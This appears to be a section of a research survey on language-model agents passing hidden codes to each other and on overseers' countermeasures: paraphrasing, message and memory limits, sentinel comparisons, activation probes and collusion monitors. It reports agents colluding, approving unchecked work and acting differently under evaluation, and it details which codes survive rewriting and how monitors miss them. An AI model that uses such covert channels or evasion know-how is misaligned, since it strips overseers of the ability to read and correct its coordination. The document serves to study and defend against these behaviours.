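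Buscemi and colleagues recommend that overseers look for messages that are less random than they should be, because all four models left this trace even though their behaviour varied. That could work for numbers that are supposed to be random. Ordinary sentences are never random, so overseers would need an accurate picture of what honest agents write. Sol's incident updates would probably be hard to catch this way, since each reads like a normal summary.

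### Slang in a simulated society

The company Emergence AI runs simulations with no single game to win. Its *Emergence World* describes a shared environment in which agents run continuously for weeks. In September 2026 the company reported that groups of agents had developed their own slang. The slang began to develop within days, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). Satya Nitta, the company's executive chair, said the agents "were not instructed to invent a language."

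Some of the slang is easy to explain. Agents running on DeepSeek models called an agent that makes tools for others a "forge-smith". Agents running on Anthropic models used "name-first" to praise an agent that put its name to a statement and took responsibility for it. One of them described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The "cold hands" were apparently independent reviewers, so the phrase seems to describe a document that became more accurate with each of three reviews. The meaning of another sentence, about a "valve that can't be ghosted", remained unclear.

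Slang like this is a private code as long as outsiders can't read it, even if the agents don't mean to exclude anyone. It isn't steganography, which hides the existence of a message, because a phrase about paper eating cold hands is bound to attract attention. Odd phrases also don't necessarily carry much information. Agents running on Mistral models used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that others would judge them by their past behaviour. A phrase repeated that often is easy to learn from context and adds little new information each time.

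Even so, unintended jargon can prevent an overseer from understanding the messages. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that people could not understand up to half of the messages. How serious that is depends partly on whether the readers had seen the earlier conversation, since a person who joins a group of specialists late will also miss much of what they say. If readers can understand the messages after going through that conversation, the problem is mainly the time and effort it takes, and another model could help by compiling a glossary.

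Replacing a strange sentence with a plain one would help show whether the slang affects what agents do. An overseer can also ask several agents what the sentence means, as bridge players may ask about an opponent's bid, and compare their answers. But an overseer would have reason to ask about an odd phrase like "cold hands" and not about an ordinary-sounding one like "the investigation team remains assigned."

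## Rewriting the messages that language models exchange

An overseer who can't tell which ordinary phrases carry a code can have a paraphraser rewrite all of them. Paraphrasing is a kind of noise suited to language, because it varies the wording but is meant to keep the meaning.

### Codes that rewriting removes and codes that it keeps

Suppose the sender reports the results of a building inspection to the receiver and hides a yes or no in the report. It could write "the lift needs a new part" for yes and "the lift requires a new part" for no. If a paraphraser rewrites the report and chooses the verb itself, the receiver can no longer recover the answer.

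The sender could instead signal yes by mentioning only the north wing and no by mentioning only the lift. Every faithful paraphrase keeps the subject of the message, so this code survives. To remove it, the overseer would have to decide which facts belong in the message, which requires knowledge of the task.

### Rewriting a model's written reasoning

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) showed that a language model can benefit from a code in text that it writes and then reads back. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views. The only clues to those views were the user's year of birth and a remark such as "I liked the president who was elected when I was 20", so the model first had to work out the election year. They taught it to open its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different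 election. The model then agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Opening sentences chosen at random did not help.

To test paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid random bits in a model's answers. They expected the programs to hide information better than the models would. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the answers, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. One version of the paraphraser kept the whole meaning. The other, called context-aware, also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it. The stronger GPT-4 wrote most of the original answers. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a weaker model to do the rewriting because a paraphraser that can read a hidden message might also preserve it.

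Before the answers were rewritten, some of the codes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, almost all carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per thousand characters. On mathematics questions, the rewritten answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. On general instructions, rewriting lowered the score by 8%.

A low average can hide an occasional large leak. One code put its payload into invented acronyms, which the paraphraser often left unchanged because it couldn't distinguish them from real ones. A version of this code that avoided suspicious-looking answers still passed an average of 2 bits. Its 30-bit payload could pick out one item in a billion. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, that average means about 8% of the answers delivered the entire payload.

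A weak paraphraser will also leave some choices unchanged because it can't work out how to change them safely. In a computer program, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be swapped, so their order can carry a hidden bit. It may detect that a large prime number could hide a message but be unable to generate another prime to replace it.

Roger and Greenblatt did not let the hidden codes adapt to the paraphraser. They assumed that developers would build the paraphraser after training the model, so the model could not learn a way around it. That assumption is weaker for two agents that learn from each other during a conversation, even if their weights never change.

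### Choices of meaning and the cost to a software team

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, called paraphrasing insufficient. Their framework covers AI agents that use hidden messages to coordinate against their designers' rules. They proved that with an ideal paraphraser, the capacity of the hidden channel is at most the semantic entropy, the uncertainty about what a message will mean given its context. A real model might fall far short of this limit, but Hopper and colleagues' result on wardens who replace messages implies that players with a shared key can come close to it when all the meanings are equally likely.

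For example, an agent that must announce the order in which it will do five unrelated jobs can choose among 120 orders, which could carry up to 6.9 bits. The overseer could shuffle the jobs, but the order may depend on events that only the agent has seen. Motwani and colleagues also warn that changing the meaning of messages can leave agents with conflicting records of what they said to each other. Rewriting also delays every message, even when it keeps the meaning.

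A test with ChatDev, a system in which language models act as the staff of a software company, suggests that these drawbacks can be serious. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) report how often the team succeeded in ten attempts at writing each of five small programs. The table counts full successes.

| Program | No rewriting | Plain rewriting | Context-aware rewriting |
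|---|---|---|---|
| Maze generator | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Painter | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2048 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Word game | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Poker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 50 | 15 | 4 | 3 |

Complete failures rose from 16 to 30 with plain rewriting and to 33 with context-aware rewriting. The overall decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten attempts are too few to judge any one program, and Painter accounts for much of the change. Excluding Painter, full successes fell from 8 of 40 to 4 with plain rewriting and 2 with context-aware rewriting. Poker never fully succeeded, but seven of its ten attempts partly succeeded without rewriting and none did with it.

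The damage was much greater than it was to Roger and Greenblatt's single answers. One possible reason is that a software team depends on a long chain of messages. If each rewritten message has a 95% chance of remaining usable, there is a 36% chance that all the messages in a chain of 20 will be usable. Messages about software also contain many names and values that have to stay exact.

The test predates the strongest current models, which may make fewer mistakes when they rewrite. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that hidden channels remained after rewriting, but the test measured only whether the programs worked, not how much information those channels carried.

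### Six codes in loan summaries

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measured which codes survive rewriting. They trained a language model to summarise loan applications and, separately, to accept or reject an applicant from the summary alone. In this artificial task, the right decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The applicant's finances indicated the right decision only about 70% of the time. Each summary signalled the nationality through one of six codes, without stating it openly.

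With the original messages, the model made the right decision every time with all six codes. Anwar and colleagues then tried a mild paraphraser, instructed to keep every detail, and an aggressive one, instructed to disrupt any possible hidden channel. The table shows how often the model was still right.

| What the code varied | Type of code | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
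| Upper-case or lower-case headings | Layout | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Layout | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | Wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral or sceptical report | Content | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Content | 100% | 100% |

Both codes hidden in the messages' content survived almost unchanged, as expected from the argument about meaning. But the mild paraphraser also left three of the four simpler codes largely intact, although a person following a style guide could remove any of them.

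The aggressive paraphraser may not have erased the code based on "employment" and "job", even though the receiver was right only 38% of the time. There were only two possible decisions, so a receiver that reversed every answer would have been right 62% of the time. The model had learned the code only from the original summaries, so these scores may understate how well a receiver could learn to read it in rewritten ones.

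Aggressive rewriting also changed facts in the summaries. A language model that compared the summaries before and after rewriting flagged lost or changed content in 16% of them, compared with 3% under mild rewriting. For example, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, and "12 years" became "a decade and a half". Anwar and colleagues also rewrote 2,000 summaries that contained no code and had a model use them to decide on the applicants. It rejected 59% of the applicants who should have been rejected, down from 67%, apparently because the new wording was vaguer about high expenses and other bad signs.

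Anthropic also uses paraphrasing to look for codes. It trains one copy of a model on another model's reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrase of that reasoning. If both copies do equally well, the original wording probably held no important hidden information. Anwar and colleagues object that the copies would also do equally well if the paraphraser had left a code intact.

They also trained a paraphraser to translate a code instead of erasing it. A model tracked a series of coin flips in writing, using "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Training rewarded the paraphraser when a second model that hadn't learned these code words could use the text about as well as the model that wrote it, and penalised rewrites that changed the writer's answer. After training, the second model could use the reasoning almost as well as the writer. Such a translator keeps the hidden information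 in the message but lets the overseer read it and decide whether to pass it on. Building one requires access to the receiver and a task that shows what information the receiver got from the message.

### Rewriting before and after a code forms

Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing on codes that language models had developed themselves. They used their incident game, in which the sender knows which of four network connections is malicious and must keep this from the receiver. Sol played both roles, and another copy of it rewrote each update after the monitor approved it. This copy saw only the update and the public report, and the players were not told about the rewriting.

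The first test used ten finished games. The receivers kept their histories of the original updates but then read rewritten ones. They identified 72 of 160 findings, or 45%, compared with 158, or 98.8%, before the rewriting. The drop was statistically significant in nine of the ten games. The guaranteed minimum information per update fell from about 1.9 bits to 0.14.

In the second test, the paraphraser rewrote every update from the first exchange onward. Dineen and colleagues compared three new pairs with three others that had the same sequence of findings but no rewriting. Each pair with rewriting was behind its counterpart after 20 rounds, but all three had a working code after 60. The table gives the number of correct answers in the 16 final checks.

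| Pair | No rewriting | Rewriting throughout | Rewriting throughout, but a standard reply at the end | Rewriting throughout, but no history at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 (75%) | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) | 4 | 6 |

The last two columns show that the receivers relied on both the rewritten text and their memory of earlier rounds. When the researchers substituted a rewritten update about a different finding, the receivers chose that finding in 42 of 48 checks.

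It matters when the rewriting starts, because the players can learn from what the paraphraser does. If messages are rewritten only after a game is finished, the receiver has already learned the sender's original phrases but now sees different ones. It gets no feedback on the new phrases, so it can't relearn the code. If rewriting starts with the first exchange, the receiver never sees the originals and learns what the rewritten phrases mean. The sender remembers only its own wording, but it sees which connection the receiver chose, so it can drop distinctions that the paraphraser erases and repeat those that get through. The small networks of Foerster and colleagues adapted to noise during training in much the same way.

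The surviving codes carried more information per character than Roger and Greenblatt's results suggest. An accuracy of 75% among four findings implies at least 0.8 bits per update, and 87.5% implies about 1.3. Sol's updates are about 110 characters long, so the codes carried roughly 7 to 11 bits per thousand characters, compared with Roger and Greenblatt's 3. The estimate is rough because it comes from three pairs with 16 checks each. The difference may come from learning, from using a paraphraser as capable as the players, or from changes the paraphraser made to the facts.

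Those changes were common. In 45 of the 160 rewrites in the first test, logs that were available or awaiting review in the update became logs under active review. Dineen and colleagues judged that only 28 rewrites kept the facts of an original message that was faithful to the report. On these, the receivers' correct answers fell from 28 to 12 (43%). The receivers did about as well on the other 132, with 60 correct answers (45%). The changed facts therefore probably do not explain most of the disruption, although 28 messages are too few to be sure.

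Changed facts are a bigger problem for interpreting the second test. Suppose the paraphraser tends to turn one of the sender's phrases into a claim that a review is under way, but keeps another as a statement that logs are available. The receiver can then use the facts in the rewritten update to tell two findings apart, even without the original wording. The code survives because of the paraphraser's mistakes, and a more faithful paraphraser might have blocked it.

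The three games with rewriting throughout contained 74 added claims of active review. In only 10 of their 48 final checks did the original and the rewrite both stay within the report and state the same facts. The receivers got nine of these ten right, but they also got six right when a standard reply replaced the message, where guessing would normally get two or three. The sample is therefore too small, and the receivers' guesses too lucky, to show that a code survived faithful rewriting. The players may also have learned part of the code from changed facts in earlier rounds.

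### Stricter limits on messages and memory

If rewriting leaves too much freedom, the overseer can restrict the sender's messages or the receiver's memory. The table shows the receiver's accuracy with four possible secrets, where guessing gives 25%.

| Restriction | Hidden information that can remain | Cost to honest work | Result with Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard reply | None in the text | The sender can report nothing new | 27.5% |
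| A menu of four sentences | Up to 2 bits per message | The sender can say only four things | 95% |
| A form with fixed fields | Any choice the sender has in filling it in | Unexpected facts may not fit | Not tested |
| A different paraphraser each round | Codes in content, and wording that most paraphrasers keep | Some facts change | Not tested |
| No history for the receiver | Codes that the models share from the start | The receiver forgets earlier work | 24.7% with a menu, 26.2% with written updates |

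A standard reply completely blocks codes in the text, because the sender can't choose any of the wording. In the incident game, this would lose no useful information, since the report is public and never changes, but a team that needs to exchange new findings couldn't use it. The sender might also signal outside the text, for instance by getting a message blocked, since the receiver's history shows when the monitor has blocked an update.

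A small menu of sentences is unsafe unless it has fewer sentences than there are secrets worth passing, and even then it can leak information. With two sentences for four secrets, the sender could still reveal which half of the list contained the secret. The overseer could also choose at random among sentences with the same meaning, which would block the code without affecting the honest message.

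A form helps most when the overseer can check each entry. Three yes-or-no fields allow eight different messages, or 3 bits. The sender can use all 3 bits for a code if the overseer knows none of the right answers, but can't use any if the overseer knows all three.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested a related idea with travel-planning agents, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe. The system turned free-form requests into a structured format, withheld personal data that the task didn't need and checked each action. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and the agents could still do complex planning. The experiment measured open leaks during attacks by outsiders. Two cooperating agents might still hide a code in the entries the format allows.

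Changing the paraphraser every round might prevent the players from adapting to how one model rewrites messages. It resembles shuffling the four door symbols for every message instead of once per game. Dineen and colleagues used the same model with the same instructions throughout, so their results don't show how much this would help. Different paraphrasers may also preserve the same features, such as the order of the facts, and a code could use those.

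Erasing the receiver's history worked well against codes that the players had to learn. Dineen and colleagues cleared the history throughout play in the menu game, but only for the final checks in the incident game. Limiting the history to the last eight rounds did little, since Sol could still read a finished code.

Erasure fails when two models would choose the same code without any history. In separate tests, Dineen and colleagues openly asked pairs of Sol agents to coordinate and gave them 64 sentences containing meaningless tags, such as "The reference tag is tqnzqvji." Before exchanging any messages, the pairs matched tags to numbers correctly 90.6% of the time, perhaps by putting the tags in alphabetical order. In another test, the sender signaled one of 16 numbers by writing its own descriptions of the weather and time of day. New receivers identified the number 59.4% of the time,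 compared with about 6% by chance.

Those agents had permission to signal, and the incident game gave them much less to build on. But an overseer who relies on erasing histories would first need to check what new copies of the models can already communicate to each other. Erasing histories also removes the agents' record of decisions, corrections and unfinished work, which many long projects depend on.

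## Adversary agents that watch language-model games

Rewriting messages and erasing histories both interfere with honest work, but an overseer can instead have another model, the adversary, watch the game without interfering. In the three-player training of small networks, the adversary's success affected the sender's reward. Most adversaries in language-model studies only follow a prompt or learn from recordings of finished games. What they detect depends largely on what they can see.

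| What the adversary sees | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Odd wording and open disclosure | Meanings that the players learned in earlier rounds |
| All messages and the true secrets | A link between wording and secret | Secrets that nobody thought to check |
| The players' actions and rewards | Choices that suggest hidden coordination | Messages that nobody has acted on yet |
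| The players' activations | Internal patterns like those in its training examples | Collusion unlike those examples |

### From one message to the whole record

The monitor in the incident game judged each update alone and never saw the earlier rounds that gave the phrases their meaning. An overseer with the transcripts and the true secrets can sort the messages by secret and look for wording that goes with each one. In the four-door game, an overseer that learns after each round where the prize was needs 4⅓ rounds on average to work out a fixed one-to-one code. The receiver may learn more slowly if it hears only whether its guess was right. The overseer takes longer when the wording is free, because it also has to work out which words matter.

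Dineen and colleagues used such records to build the dictionary that let them decode early messages better than the receiver had at the time. They point out that stored conversations may therefore contain secrets that no receiver has extracted yet. But an overseer often learns the true secret late, so this method may reveal a leak only after the harm is done.

The board game Decrypto gives an adversary a similar record. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) had language models play a three-player version. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve never sees. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a hint about the keyword for each digit. Bob and Eve separately guess the code, and then everyone sees the answer. If earlier hints for the digit 3 were "lightning" and "Zeus", Eve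 can guess that a new hint about storms also means 3. On the first turn, Eve has no earlier hints to use and can only guess among the 24 possible codes.

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob, then replayed them with different models as Eve. DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 codes, Claude 3.7 intercepted 14, and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B intercepted about six. DeepSeek-R1's games lasted 6.3 turns on average, so it intercepted about one code in four.

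When language models played Alice and Bob, Eve usually won. The models were poor at judging what Eve could work out. Lupu and colleagues asked some of them to predict Eve's guess, and most expected Eve to guess correctly on nearly every turn, even the first. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no special training for the game, so newer senders may be harder to intercept.

### Watching what the players do

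An adversary can also search the players' actions for collusion, meaning secret coordination against the aims of whoever runs the agents. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reading messages. Groups of agents divided up work such as software tasks or hospital transfers, and two of the agents also had a private channel.

The action-based measure uses regret, the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's own. If the others could each have earned 4 more points and the pair only 1 more, the advantage is 3. For the message-based measure, GPT-5.4 rated the signs of collusion in the conversations from 0 to 5.

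Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models and compared each with a group that had no private channel. When the pair was told to maximize their joint reward, their advantage rose in 15 models, and the message rating rose by at least one point in 15. With a private channel but no such instruction, the advantage rose in 11 models and the rating in only two.

Nakamura and colleagues call it hidden collusion when only the advantage rises. But they counted a rise of any size, and about half the models would show one by chance, so 11 out of 19 is weak evidence. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to plan, which could have helped them even without intent to exclude the others.

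Some agents did the reverse. They used their messages to plan collusion but often took ordinary actions, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An adversary would report these agents if it read only their messages, but would miss the plan if it saw only their actions.

### Comparing the receiver with an outsider

Anwar and colleagues define steganography by its effect on decisions. They give the same message to the receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. They then measure how much the message improves each model's performance on a chosen task:

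I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X)

I_sen = U_sen(Y | X, Z) − U_sen(Y | X)

Z is the message, X is the other information available to both models, and Y is the right answer. U is the best average score that a model can reach, such as its accuracy. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements, and dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap:

gap = I_rec − I_sen

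normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy in the four-door game from 25% to 95%, and the sentinel's from 25% to 32%. The improvements are 70 and 7 percentage points, so the gap is 63 points and the normalised gap is 63/70, or 0.9. This means the sentinel misses 90% of the message's value to the receiver. If both models improve by 70 points, the gap is zero, because the sentinel can use the message as well as the receiver can.

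In the incident game, Sol's updates raised the receiver's accuracy by about 71 points over a standard reply, while a copy without the history scored about 1 point above guessing. These results give a rough estimate of 0.98 for the normalised gap.

Cachin's definition compares coded text with innocent text, so the overseer has to know what innocent text looks like. Anwar and colleagues' measure doesn't require that knowledge, and it can even reveal a code that leaves no statistical trace, provided the code changes what the receiver does. It also gives most weight to information that matters, so one hidden bit that settles an important decision can produce a large gap. This helps with Schroeder de Witt's objection that a low-capacity channel can still leak the most damaging fact.

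Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created. They first applied a simple cipher to a growing share of the words in a model's written reasoning, and showed the ciphered version only to the sentinel. With equally capable models, the normalised gap rose from 0 with no cipher to 1 with every word ciphered.

They also used the models that had learned code words for coin flips. The gap was 0.92 when the receiver knew four code words and the sentinel knew none, and 0.29 when the sentinel knew two of the four. But it was 0.70 when the receiver knew two code words and the sentinel knew none, even though the sentinel was again missing only two of the receiver's words. Counting the words a sentinel doesn't know is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it can do. Sentinels given more time to reason worked out the code words more often, and the gap shrank.

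In a third experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it added a hidden flaw to a program. The sentinel had to find the secret input that would trigger the flaw. The gap grew as GPT-4.1 trained on more examples. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because related models can decode each other's ciphers more easily. Anwar and colleagues also suggest that stricter safeguards may have limited GPT-5's performance.

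The result depends on the task the overseer chooses. When the cipher changed words but left numbers readable, the sentinel could still use the reasoning to solve math problems, and the gap was near zero. On the same texts, the gap was large when the task was to detect remarks about being tested.

The gap also depends on the sentinel's ability. A weak sentinel can create a gap even if nobody has hidden anything, because it doesn't understand the message. It can also gain more than the receiver because it starts from a lower score. In one loan experiment, both models made the right decision 88% of the time with the summary, but the sentinel had improved twice as much, so the normalised gap was −1.

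Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the measure. The overseer must be able to copy the message and show it to both models, test their responses without real consequences, and see the effect within the test. A receiver that waits a month before using the information would escape detection. A receiver that deliberately does badly in the test might too, though they think this would be hard if it doesn't know which sentinel it has to match.

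### Probing the players' activations

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tried to detect collusion from the players' activations. They built a benchmark, NARCBench, whose training part has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses two options and votes. For example, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients should receive a liver, and the hospital's largest donor has privately asked it to choose the less suitable patient.

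Every scenario has an honest version and a version in which two agents have secret instructions to support the worse option. The two can plan in private before the public discussion. In some runs, they disobeyed or failed to coordinate, which left 36 colluding runs for training.

Rose and colleagues then trained an activation probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They recorded activations from the middle layers of each agent's model at the end of its public messages. The probe learned a direction, d, that separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is

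s = z · d = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where z is the list of its activations, rescaled to a common range. With only two activations and d = (0.8, −0.6), an agent with z = (1.2, −0.5) scores 0.96 + 0.30 = 1.26. An agent with z = (−0.4, 0.3) scores −0.50, so the first looks more like a colluder. The real lists can contain thousands of numbers.

Collusion involves at least two agents, so the adversary has to combine the agents' scores. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the four scores are 1.3, 1.1, −0.2 and −0.4, Peak Suspicion gives 1.3 and Deception Split gives 1.5. If a tense topic raises all four scores to 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, Peak Suspicion still gives 1.3 but Deception Split falls to 0.2. Deception Split also assumes that the overseer knows how many agents are colluding.

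The Asymmetry Probe combines Deception Split with the average and spread of the scores. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and trains a second classifier on all their activations. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores. Rose and colleagues argue that no single method is likely to be best everywhere, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is.

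### A card count hidden in table talk

NARCBench's hardest test for a reader of transcripts is a four-player blackjack game in which two of the players are a card-counting team. A card counter adds 1 for each low card dealt and subtracts 1 for each high card, so a high count means many high cards remain, which favours the players. One teammate, the Counter, learns whether the count is low, medium or high and has to signal it to the other, the Big Player, through casual table talk. The Big Player bets heavily when the count is high and sits out when it is low.

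Each team invents its own code in private before the game. One team based its code on sentence type, another on the pace of the chat, and a third on the chat's subject. The Counter's instructions forbid suspicious words and repeated phrases. Rose and colleagues ran 20 games of eight hands with a team and 20 in which everyone played honestly.

The teams had mixed success. The correlation between the Big Player's bets and the count averaged 0.42 but ranged from −0.88 to 0.95. For the other players, it averaged about zero. So an overseer who could see the cards and bets could find some teams without reading the chat. But with only eight hands, an honest player's random bets would reach a correlation of 0.5 about one time in ten.

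Rose and colleagues also had language models judge the table talk. The table shows how the results varied with the model and the help it received.

| Judge | Help given to the judge | Colluding games caught (of 20) | Honest games wrongly flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Warning about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Warning and blackjack examples | 2 | 0 |
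| Qwen3-32B | Committee examples | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Warning about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Warning and blackjack examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Committee examples | 11 | 0 |

Claude's score of 11 out of 20 is the fairest one to compare with the probes' results, because the probes had also learned only from committees. But its perfect score with blackjack examples shows the chat contained enough evidence. Claude needed to know what kind of code to look for, and an overseer often won't know that in advance.

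The usual measure for the probes is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the AUROC of each method on the blackjack games.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
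| Deception Split | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00, although none of the probes had been trained on blackjack. But an overseer has to choose a method before knowing which one will work. Sorted Concatenation, for example, was perfect on three models but scored only 0.77 on the fourth.

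The probes did worse on six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code or writing a news story, where the best method for each model averaged between 0.72 and 0.93.

The probes may also have learned to recognise secret instructions instead of collusion. Only the colluders had been told to hide something, and those instructions were still in their context when Rose and colleagues recorded the activations. The researchers varied the scenarios and writing styles, and gave all the agents the same prompt for the final vote. They also checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents, but neither group had secret instructions, so the check doesn't rule out this explanation.

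### Collusion without instructions

Rose and colleagues next tried the probes on agents that had no instructions to collude. In one environment, two agents repeatedly accept or reject each other's work, but a fault limits message length, so neither can send enough for the other to check its work properly. Some agents accept the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. According to Claude Sonnet 5, an agent put the coordination into words in only two of those 229 rounds.

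The probes were trained on committees of Qwen3-32B agents, and the agents in this test also ran on a Qwen3 model. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64. The three methods based only on the agents' scores did no better than guessing. An agent that drifts into approving unchecked work may lack the internal signs of following a secret plan, which would explain why the probes transferred so poorly.

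Some of the 229 rounds may not have been collusion. Rose and colleagues counted a round if at least one agent colluded, although their definition requires two. They also say that the agents may just have shown poor judgement. If so, the agents had no coordination to mention, and the figure of two out of 229 is weak evidence of how well agents hide a plan.

A second test imitated the incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution for others to use, too few to judge the probes.

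### Access, adaptation and false alarms

Probes require access to the players' activations during the game. A company can read these from models it runs itself, and an AI provider can read them from its own models, but a customer who rents a model usually can't. If the sender and receiver belong to different companies, there may be nobody with access to both models' activations.

Players may also learn to behave differently when they are watched. When Rose and colleagues told Qwen3-32B agents that they were in an evaluation, the agents still colluded. Deception Split's average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.89 to 0.82, while Activation Alignment's rose from 0.55 to 0.66. Rose and colleagues also cite a study by Das and colleagues in which colluders learned of the monitoring. Probes still ranked most of them above honest agents, but the share caught at a fixed alarm threshold sometimes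 fell sharply. Telling players about monitoring is a milder test than training them to avoid the probe.

An overseer built from the same model as the players might collude with them. The monitor in the incident game was another copy of Sol, and it approved some updates whose initials spelled out the answer, which could have been leniency or a mistake. But a related model may also be better at reading the code than an unrelated one, as the GPT-4.1 sentinels perhaps were.

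*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) describes a game that could help test such an overseer. One copy of a model knows which of two words is the target and describes both, and a separate copy tries to identify the target. An overseer could put its monitor in the second role. If the monitor identifies the target in this game but never reports similar signals in real conversations, it would deserve suspicion.

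False alarms are a serious problem when collusion is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involves collusion and an adversary checks 100,000, there are 100 colluding conversations to find and 99,900 honest ones that could trigger a false alarm. The first row of the table uses the best result for Llama 3.1-70B on NARCBench's other tasks, where Deception Split caught 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

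| Adversary | Colluding conversations caught | Honest conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama probe: catches 38%, flags 1% of honest ones | 38 | 999 | 3.7% |
| Claude, warned about card counting: catches 95%, flags 45% | 95 | 44,955 | 0.2% |
| Imaginary detector: catches 100%, flags 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A high AUROC doesn't solve this, because it doesn't measure how many honest conversations an adversary will flag at a useful threshold. The blackjack test is also too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. An adversary that wrongly flags 14% of honest games would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20 in the test.

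Collecting evidence over several conversations would help. If the evidence in each of five independent conversations is three times as likely under collusion as without it, the combined evidence is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely. Odds of collusion of about 1 in 1,000 then become roughly 1 in 4, enough to justify a closer look. Rose and colleagues describe a way to keep adding evidence while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but they have not yet tested it.

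None of these studies trained language-model players alongside an adversary that was learning to read their code, as Abadi and Andersen did with small networks. In the legibility experiments, the provers and verifier trained against each other, but the verifier checked whether answers were correct. Mathew and colleagues, whose work Anwar and colleagues cite, came closer. They trained language models against an overseer, and simple hidden messages emerged. Adversaries that took no part in such training could test the players afterward, as the new Eves did with Abadi and Andersen's networks.
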